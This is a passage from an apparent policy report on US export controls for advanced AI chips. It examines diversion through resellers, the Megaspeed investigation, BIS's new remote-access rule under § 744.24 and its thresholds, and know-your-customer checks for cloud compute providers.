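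Still, BIS could publish the questions it wants applicants to answer without publishing every reason for refusing. An honest company needs to know before it applies whether to spend money on guards, customer checks or a new ownership structure. Clear questions would also help BIS, because 30 days is a short time to investigate a company's owners and customers if the application leaves many of them out. Without stated criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS approved a company for its controls or for its government's good relations with Washington. The rule itself put G42 and Core42 on the list by name, so later applicants can learn little from their approval about what a successful application looks like.

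Unless the two companies become US companies, they would need to apply by about 2 March 2027 to be sure of an answer before their approval ends.

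## Why is it hard to know who ends up using a chip?

A supplier that relies on the UAE list or on the exemption for American companies has to know who will receive the chips, and often who will use them. Most AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them, and each company mainly keeps records of its own customers.

### From the factory to the tenant's customer

Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia buys 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia chips. It rents half the servers to a software company in Jakarta, which sells an AI service to its own customers.

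The foundry in Taiwan that makes the 800 chips knows whose design it is using and how many chips it has made, but not who will buy them. Its records are misleading if the designer is a front for somebody else, which is why BIS vets designers.

Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that there are only a few major distributors and that they rarely sell to end customers. They usually work with resellers, many of which are small firms around the world.

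In this example, the server maker knows it sold 100 servers to a distributor, and the distributor knows it sold them to a reseller in Singapore. Each should have a purchase order, an invoice, transport documents and whatever the buyer stated about the end user. US rules require exporters to keep such records for at least five years, as Mondaq notes. But when the reseller sells the servers to the Malaysian data centre, only those two companies hold the records of that sale. If the servers came from a factory in Asia, they may never have entered the United States, so there may be no American export filing to check the records against.

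An invoice may not even show which country the servers went to. Fortune (2025) reported in March that customers with billing addresses in Singapore generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but a customer billed in Singapore can have the servers delivered elsewhere.

After delivery, the data centre's owner may be the only company that knows where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules in the EAR do not require an inventory log. BIS can add up the quantities in licence applications and export filings, but the total is the number of chips shipped over the years, not the number on site today. If the Malaysian owner quietly sold 20 of its 100 servers, BIS's total would still be 100.

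The owner has a contract with the Jakarta company and can see which machines that company uses, but it has no contract with the company's customers and may not know their names. One of those customers could be a Chinese company, or a broker that rents out the computing power again.

From Nvidia to the tenant's customer, this order changes hands or users six times: to the server maker, the distributor, the reseller, the data centre, the tenant and the tenant's customer. Suppose each company has a 95% chance of correctly identifying the next one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six records are right is:

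0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

In practice the errors are not independent, because a buyer who wants to hide will look for the company that asks the fewest questions. One careless reseller can therefore undo much of the others' careful work.

The law does not fill these gaps. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge", which BIS defines broadly, that the reseller intends to divert them. The reseller is liable, but BIS would need the reseller's records to prove a breach. Avellar and Grunewald think that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. They see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

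### What prosecutors allege and what researchers have counted

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who the final users would be. According to Fortune, the transactions were worth about $390 million. If the allegations are true, the suppliers had a record of the end user, but it was wrong. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore began its investigation after an anonymous tip, not at another government's request.

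Singapore has since brought more charges. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports 41 charges against an executive of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International. Prosecutors say the companies made 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025, and had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The wider case now involves five people and six companies. It may overlap with the fraud case from 2025, so adding the two sets of figures could result in double counting.

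The purchases averaged about 22 servers. Assuming eight H100s per server, that is about 179 chips per purchase, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have required advance notice only above roughly 200. Together, the 917 servers would have held more than 7,300 chips, but someone who saw only one order could easily have thought it was too small to matter.

The US Department of Justice (2026) said in a November joint statement with the Commerce Department that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The statement does not give the number of convictions.

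In a 2026 American case, prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme included showing inspectors replicas of servers that had already left. The replicas would have made the inspection appear to match the paperwork.

Researchers have also looked for chips in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were included in much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without the relevant credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about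 $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The chips that C4ADS counted were worth about $15 million in total. This is a minimum, because the researchers could include only chips named in documents they could find. The Justice Department's "billions" is more than 60 times as much, even if it means only one billion, but it is a total of allegations, some of which courts may not accept.

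Neither figure shows what share of exported chips is diverted. Prosecutors find cases through tips and suspicious transactions, so their cases are not a random sample, and a smuggler with convincing paperwork may not appear in either count. The evidence makes it hard to dismiss diversion as small-scale smuggling, but anyone deciding how strict a general licence should be would also want to know whether one chip in 20 or one in 200 is diverted.

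### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, quickly became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024, and much of what the public knows comes from news investigations, not court findings.

According to a New York Times investigation that Shilov summarises in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors. *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, a Head Topics news digest that draws on Reuters, dates the company to 2015, when it was called 7Road International. It took its present name in March 2023.

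The New York Times reported that Megaspeed quickly bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

If Megaspeed were owned by a company from a restricted country, it would have needed a licence for these chips even if they never left Malaysia. According to the Head Topics digest, its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singaporean company. The two companies have the same office address, and the same two people are their only listed officers. A supplier that looked up Megaspeed's parent would have found a company in Singapore, and would then have had to find out who owns Swiftdata.

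C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who "may have ties" to China, while Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has any such ties. Even if C4ADS is right, Megaspeed may not have a parent headquartered in China, because a company can have Chinese investors or a Chinese founder without having a Chinese parent.

The Head Topics digest reports that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but that it spent less than $1 million in cash on investing activities in 2024. It presumably bought most of its equipment on credit or with other financing. A supplier would want to know who provided that financing, because a customer that pays for the servers in advance may be the real buyer.

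Megaspeed also faces two separate suspicions. One is that some of its chips went to China, which would be diversion if nobody had a licence. The other is that Chinese companies used its chips remotely while the hardware stayed in Southeast Asia. Such remote use may well have been lawful at the time, because BIS introduced its control on renting out large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries only in November 2026.

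A physical count could help with the first suspicion. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to a summary on Ben's Bites. The Chinese universities in C4ADS's study paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000 chips, and probably fewer because servers contain other expensive parts. Tens of thousands of chips would be a substantial share of Megaspeed's imports. The chips Nvidia did not see could have been in storage or at sites it did not visit, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling.

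The official investigation has been slow. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. The decision followed criticism of the delay from lawmakers and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but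 did not state that they had diverted anything. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) also gives the ground as a risk, and adds that BIS will review the companies' licence applications with a presumption of denial.

During those 17 months, another supplier could have checked the Entity List and found nothing. Nvidia's "no sell" list is a private company's decision, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns that a supplier can cut off a buyer this way without official notice. Faster listing would help only for a while. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) points out that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so officials have to keep adding names.

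US authorities had not announced any charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026. The company says it complies with US export controls, and has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that reportedly owns one of the other six listed firms, denies that the firm ever diverted restricted chips.

Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said officials had investigated Alice Huang and released her because there was no basis for further prosecution. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there sent imported hardware abroad. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware.

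A cautious supplier could have spotted a problem with Megaspeed. The little-known company had a Chinese predecessor and was ordering billions of dollars' worth of chips, so a supplier could have asked it to disclose its owners, financing and customers before the first delivery. Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client. But governments that can demand records and interview executives have spent two years on the case without publicly settling who controlled Megaspeed or whether its chips went to China. An exporter using a general licence would have had to judge both questions itself before shipping, probably within weeks.

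### Did Chinese subsidiaries need a licence?

Sometimes the supplier knows that its customer has a Chinese parent, and the disagreement is over the law. This happened between May 2025 and May 2026.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters rule for some items from § 744.23 of the EAR, a section on end users and end uses, to § 742.6, according to Hogan Lovells and National Law Review. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters had to decide whether the announcement also covered the older headquarters requirement.

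The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026, with the claim that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS said in published guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied all along.

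Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers generally described the guidance as a clarification. Crowell & Moring (2026) likewise wrote that BIS had resolved an ambiguity left by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule. The Reuters report in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) was more critical, calling the gap a potential loophole that the Commerce Department itself had created.

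Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued in Asianet Newsable's *US Commerce Dept closes loophole for AI chip exports to Chinese firms* that a lack of enforcement had potentially let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips "all legally and without a license". He thought they had very likely done so at scale. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap.

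BIS has the better argument on the text. A press release about enforcement does not repeal a regulation, and the requirement was still in § 742.6 after the move. A sale to a Chinese subsidiary in September 2025, for example, was therefore probably unlawful without a licence. But an exporter accused over that sale could reasonably reply that BIS had announced it would not enforce the rule that contained the paragraph, and then left the question open for a year. That might matter a good deal to a court deciding whether to punish the exporter.

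The dispute probably affected sellers differently. Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips* reports that an Nvidia official told Reuters the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told Nvidia in a formal letter that it needed a licence. It is less clear what the server makers and resellers between Nvidia and the final buyer had been told.

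It is also unclear how many chips were involved. One unnamed industry source guessed that it could be hundreds of thousands, but there is no published method behind the figure. Even if the guess is right, not all of those chips were necessarily smuggled, because some buyers may have given their real names and believed they were allowed to buy.

BIS did not try to get these chips back. It said that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the EAR could, until further notice, keep using and servicing the chips they had. It also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing past breaches. McGuire complained that the guidance left another gap, because BIS did not say whether it would enforce the extra checks foundries must make on AI chip orders. The November 2026 rule later tightened the requirements for foundries.

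Exporters can use a general licence only if its conditions are clear. For a year, they could not be sure how one of the most important conditions on AI chips applied to customers with a Chinese parent company. Better customer checks would not have helped a supplier that had already found the Chinese parent but did not know what to do about it.

### Which buyers still suit a general licence?

Ordinary general licences work when inspectors can check an exporter's records against another source. For AI chips, those records may stop at a reseller, and even a complete record of ownership doesn't show a cloud tenant's customers.

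They also work when officials can trust the recipients as a group. This is much harder in a country where an established bank and a year-old company with obscure owners both count as local buyers. Megaspeed shows the risk of checking afterwards, because it was able to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips before inspectors visited. The rapid improvement of chips is probably easier to handle, by setting limits in TPP.

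But these problems are much smaller for a carmaker or university that buys servers directly from a known manufacturer and has no tenants. A buyer like this in Germany doesn't need a licence now, so a general licence with registration would add a requirement. In Singapore, the general licence would replace individual licences for buyers that currently need them, and officials would get a record of where the chips were supposed to stay.

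Officials can establish who owns a large cloud company and where it keeps its servers, but they would need a separate way to find out about its tenants. They should also avoid relying too heavily on reputation, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case accuse senior people at a well-known American company.

Resellers are the worst fit for a general licence. One might work if the reseller had to name the final owner and get the owner's confirmation before every delivery, but officials would then be getting much the same information as in an application for an individual licence.

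## Can export controls reach computing power that is rented?

For years BIS held that export controls did not reach rented computing power. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

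This advice suits a law about goods, since a customer who rents a computer never possesses it. But an AI developer mainly wants the results of the computation. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia gets the same model as if it had owned the chips, and it can copy the finished weights to China without moving any hardware.

When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, a commenter warned that China could still rent the equivalent of a supercomputer. BIS replied that it was concerned about this and was still considering how to respond, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. The AI Diffusion Rule later addressed rentals indirectly by presuming that certain cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of the model weights it controlled. That presumption lost its force with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

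BIS replaced its AI Diffusion Rule with a warning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, suppliers had to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for companies from China or another embargoed country. BIS was concerned that the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that resolved the suspicion could still go ahead, so ordinary commercial rentals remained possible.

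### A bill on remote access

Members of Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorises the EAR, to let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, as U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) shows.

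According to BillTrack50's summary, the House bill covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network, if that use poses a serious national security risk. It covers negligent as well as deliberate access. It does not seem to matter which country the chips are in, so BIS could probably use the bill to restrict a Chinese company's use of a data centre in Virginia.

The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it on 18 November 2026, but BIS had already acted without it. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

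### What triggers § 744.24

On its face, the new § 744.24 of the EAR still controls chips, not the service of renting them out. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS can also require a licence for particular shipments by telling the supplier that they present an unacceptable risk.

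The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The section does not cover data centres in the United States because nobody has exported their chips, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24, although other restrictions might still apply.

The threshold measures the computing power that restricted-country companies can use, whatever the size of the site. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt has 20,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese carmaker. The carmaker's share is:

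800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP

This is over the threshold, although it is only 4% of the site's chips. If the operator then orders 50 more servers for a German hospital, the supplier apparently needs a licence for those too, because they are going to a data centre that provides the restricted access. The operator would have to decide whether one customer is worth a licence application for every later delivery.

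WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much, though that exception was never open to restricted-country companies. Such a company still can't buy a single H100 without a licence, but under § 744.24 it can rent 757 at one site. At 40% of peak speed, the same assumption as for small orders, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow to train a leading model in a reasonable time. They could still adapt an existing model or run a finished one for many users.

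TPP is also a rate, so the threshold ignores how long the chips are rented. Renting 2,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, but renting 700 for a year does not, even though the year-long rental provides about 128 times as much computing. A contract for "500 chips" could also cross the threshold when the operator replaces its H100s with Nvidia's newer B200s, since 334 B200s are enough to exceed it by National Law Review's estimates.

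### Five hundred chips at each of two sites

Now suppose the carmaker rents 500 H100s in Frankfurt and another 500 in Madrid, from the same operator. Each site provides:

500 × 15,832 ≈ 7.9 million TPP

If the sites are separate, neither reaches 12 million, and the operator can receive new chips at both without a licence under § 744.24. If they are linked, the operator has to add them together:

7.9 million + 7.9 million ≈ 15.8 million TPP

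The carmaker has the same 1,000 chips in both cases, but in the second case a supplier that knows the facts needs a licence. To avoid this, the operator would have to cut the rental to 757 chips or run the sites separately.

BIS defines linked data centres as sites whose physical or digital connections let them work as a unified whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the same three functions with "or" instead of "and". It is therefore unclear whether linked sites must perform all three. If one is enough, two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's data might count as linked. If all three are necessary, an operator might avoid the control by turning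 one off.

Separating the sites would make it harder to train one large model on all 1,000 chips, because the chips must constantly exchange data during training. It would make little difference to a company that wants to run a finished model, since each site can serve its own users. The linking test therefore makes more sense as a limit on training than on use.

It is also uncertain whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to different customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that BIS has not clearly resolved this. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in Frankfurt, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would combine the customers' totals.

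The threshold does not combine what one company rents from different operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and have nearly five times the threshold without any operator exceeding it. The old exception for small purchases allowed buyers to split orders in a similar way.

### Models trained for somebody else

§ 744.24 can apply even when a restricted-country company does not rent the chips itself. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that the section also covers a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains models for such a company, takes part in training them or supplies the company with models.

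If a software company in Jakarta rents 800 H100s from a Malaysian data centre and uses them all to train a model for a Chinese bank, the data centre provides 12.7 million TPP "for" a Chinese company, even if the bank never logs in or appears in the data centre's accounts. Without this provision, restricted-country companies could get around the threshold by hiring a foreign contractor to do the training.

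Supplying models is a much wider category. Suppose three of the Jakarta company's 5,000 chatbot customers are Chinese. Counting all 800 chips would put the data centre over the threshold because of three small subscriptions. Counting only the computing power that serves those three customers would give a tiny figure, but somebody would have to measure it. The second reading seems more sensible, since the threshold concerns a significant volume of computing power, but a supplier would want BIS to confirm that reading before relying on it.

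### Chips that are already installed

To cover tenants who start renting after the chips have been delivered, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. WilmerHale notes that the duty falls on whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

A Spanish data centre that bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for European customers would therefore need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in March 2027. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn recipients about this rental restriction. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) identifies the notice requirement as § 744.24(e). The warning makes it harder for an operator to plead ignorance, but BIS does not learn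 from it that the Chinese company has signed a contract.

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that most sales of advanced chips to China face. The difference makes some sense because an operator can monitor a rented chip and cut off the tenant, but has no control over a chip in Shenzhen. However, BIS has not published what it will consider, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out, so an operator can't tell in advance whether a Chinese retailer has a better chance of approval than a Chinese AI developer.

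Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and warns that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold.

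It is unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a licence on 17 February. The rule refers to "future export restrictions" for operators that continue without one, which suggests limits on later deliveries more than an order to disconnect the customer. Public comments close around 19 January, so BIS will have only about four weeks before the deadline to clear up questions that operators raise.

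### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can rent any amount of computing power to a restricted-country company without a licence if it is used solely for a commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The supplier must file a report with BIS, which Holland & Knight describe as an online report under § 744.24(b)(2).

The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It can base its suggestions on what users have done or bought, or on the features of the items. BIS excludes systems that generate new content or incorporate generative models. A Chinese video app could use 5,000 H100s in Frankfurt to choose the next clip for each viewer, but it would lose the exemption if it also used the chips to write captions.

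The exemption makes commercial sense because large shopping and social media companies use recommendations constantly and BIS sees little military value in them. But it is hard to enforce, because the same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the tenant may be the only party that knows exactly what its software does. BIS would learn from a filing where to look and what the tenant had claimed, but an inspector would need usage records to test the claim.

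### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies from restricted countries already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. WilmerHale is doubtful, noting that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new statute to regulate remote access, and that the bill is still not law. Senator Dave McCormick's office likewise states in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access.

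The bill is useful evidence of what BIS and Congress thought, but it can't settle the question. Legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency may already have, and the Senate can leave a bill in committee for reasons unrelated to its legal merits. The answer may also differ between new shipments, new uses and old services.

BIS's legal authority is strongest over new shipments. There it is licensing the export of a physical chip, and the rental service matters only as the chip's end use. BIS has long licensed ordinary goods in the same way when they might go into a missile. Even if a court accepted that renting out computing power is not an export, the chip would still have to leave the United States or move between foreign countries.

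The argument is weaker when an operator lets a new tenant use chips that are already installed, because BIS then has to rely on its definition of a transfer. That definition seems wide enough, and BIS could reconcile it with the 2009 advice by saying that no rule restricted this end use at the time. But in practice the rule requires a licence for a service between two foreign companies when no goods move. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as extending export controls to services provided through the use of items.

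BIS has the most difficulty justifying control over services that began before the rule, because the operator has not received any new chips or changed how it uses the ones it has. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specifically identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS can still put pressure on such an operator by restricting its next delivery of chips, so the legal doubt may be of little use to a company that is expanding. A company that already has all the chips it wants might be more willing to challenge BIS on this.

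The rule's authorship is also unusual. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale interprets the public credit given to the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The unusual authorship probably doesn't affect the rule's validity, since BIS formally issued it, but it may help explain why the rule departs so far from BIS's earlier advice.

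### Was renting already restricted?

The 2023 headquarters rule, in § 744.23 of the EAR, covers advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS also now maintains that these words always covered cases where a company from such a country was the direct or indirect purchaser, or was the exclusive or primary remote end user of a data centre. Most people had read the rule as covering only chips that such a company would own or operate. BIS defines "primary" as more than 50% of the site's total computing power.

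On this reading, a supplier that sent chips to a Singaporean data centre in 2024 needed a licence if a Chinese tenant was going to use most of them. BIS advises companies to disclose any violations of this requirement voluntarily. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about earlier deployments as "contestable".

BIS's view has some merit. If a Chinese company orders a data centre to be built in Malaysia, pays for the chips and uses all of them, it is natural to say that the chips are "for" that company, whoever legally owns them. An exporter could hardly have claimed surprise if BIS had objected.

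The words "for an entity" contain no percentage, so they don't explain why a tenant with 51% of a site is covered and one with 49% is not. The example in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation is a cloud provider headquartered in China, and such a company would possess the chips. BIS also wrote in October 2023 that it was still considering what to do about rented computing power, which is hard to reconcile with having just restricted it. If BIS penalised a supplier for an ordinary rental from 2024, the supplier could quote BIS's own statements in its defence.

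The two controls measure different things. The following cases assume that one restricted-country company rents H100s at a single, unlinked site:

| Chips at the site | Chips the company rents | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site | Over the § 744.24 threshold? | Over 50% under § 744.23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | 67% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 80% | Yes | Yes |
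| 5,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 10% | No | No |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 5% | Yes | No |

The older control, as BIS reads it, is therefore stricter for small sites. If the data centres in Frankfurt and Madrid had only 900 H100s each, the carmaker's 500 would be 56% of either site, and keeping the two sites separate would not help. An operator could bring the share below half by adding chips for other customers, even though the carmaker's computing power would not change. The absolute threshold better measures what a company can do with its chips.

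### Room for a general licence

Much of the cloud trade needs no licence under § 744.24, because the tenants are not from restricted countries or rent too little computing power to reach the threshold. Operators with only such tenants already have something like a general licence without registration, although suppliers still have to ask them about their customers. A general licence would mainly affect operators that want to serve companies from restricted countries above the threshold.

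The rule does not offer a general licence now, but BIS could add one. Licence exceptions are unavailable under § 744.24 unless BIS provides otherwise, according to National Law Review (2026). The exemption for recommender systems works much like a general licence. BIS publishes the conditions, and the supplier decides whether it meets them and files a report without waiting for approval.

BIS could do the same for other narrow uses with little military value, such as detecting payment fraud or translating customer service messages. The safest rule would require the operator to run the software itself and let the tenant only send data and receive answers, so that the operator knows what the chips are doing. A tenant that can load its own programs could describe almost any work as fraud detection, so BIS would need stronger evidence before exempting it.

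Exempting all inference would be simpler, and the abolished scheme for pre-approved data centres largely allowed operators to rent out computing power for it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since become more cautious, and its introduction to the November rule gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for control. A finished model can help plan a cyberattack without further training, so exempting inference would give up part of what BIS is now trying to achieve.

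For tenants that need to run their own software, a licence tied to named companies would be more realistic. BIS would vet the operator and one tenant, agree a maximum amount of computing power, and let the two companies extend or change their contract within that limit without applying again. The EU's global licences and China's rare-earth licences work similarly. The limit should cover total use as well as the number of chips, because 2,000 H100s can do far more computation in a year than in a week.

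Frequent reports could make such a licence fairly safe for medium-sized rentals. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s perform this many operations in 30 days:

2,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

This is about 2% of 10²⁶, so monthly reports would give officials time to stop a tenant that was secretly training a model with that much compute. With 20,000 H100s, the tenant would get a fifth of the way there each month, and BIS would need reports every few days or a review before the project began. Even 2% is enough to train a useful smaller model, so monthly reports would not protect against every misuse.

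Suspension would work better for rented computing power than for goods that have already been shipped, because a cloud operator can end a tenant's access within minutes and still has the chips. The tenant keeps any model it has already trained and copied, so the limit on total use matters.

The legal dispute would also affect how many operators registered. A company that expects to buy more American chips has a strong reason to register, whatever its lawyers think of BIS's authority over services. One that has finished expanding might decide it doesn't need permission to rent out its own computers. Congress could remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law, and BIS could then attach the licence directly to the service.

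## What would a cloud provider have to find out about its customers?

The operator of a data centre in Frankfurt can see from its billing records that a tenant is renting 800 chips, but not that the tenant's parent company is in Shanghai. To learn that, the operator has to ask the tenant and verify the answer. Banks have long done this through know-your-customer checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a version for companies that rent out AI chips, and BIS has since added parts of such a scheme to its export rules.

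### The checks in order

To identify a corporate customer, the provider first asks for its legal name and form, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax or registration number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It then checks the answers against government registries, because a customer can easily edit a certificate before emailing it.

Next, the provider would identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would record each person's full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number.

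The 25% test alone is easy to avoid. Four investors could each own 24% of a company, 96% in total, and none would reach 25%. If one of them secretly directs the other three, that investor has substantial control, but the provider would have to discover the arrangement. Export rules also depend on where companies have their headquarters, so the provider needs the name and location of every company up to the ultimate parent, and the identities of the people behind them.

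The provider then asks what the customer wants the chips for, and whether it will rent them to anyone else. Once the rental starts, the provider watches for changes. A customer that said it would run a finished model might start using the chips in a way that looks like training, or order far more of them than its project needs. Large data transfers to a country of concern would also be a reason to ask questions.

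Finally, the provider keeps records, including those of customers it turned away, and reports high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as unclear sources of funding, directors who currently work with research institutions in a country of concern, and requests for much more computing power than the most advanced models normally need. None of these proves wrongdoing, so a report should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban.

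### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", who rent out computers for customers to run their own software on. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and a later one on AI. The 2021 order was a response to hackers who rent servers briefly. In a letter to Congress quoted by LexBlog, President Trump wrote that they often moved to new servers and destroyed evidence before officials could get information through legal process.

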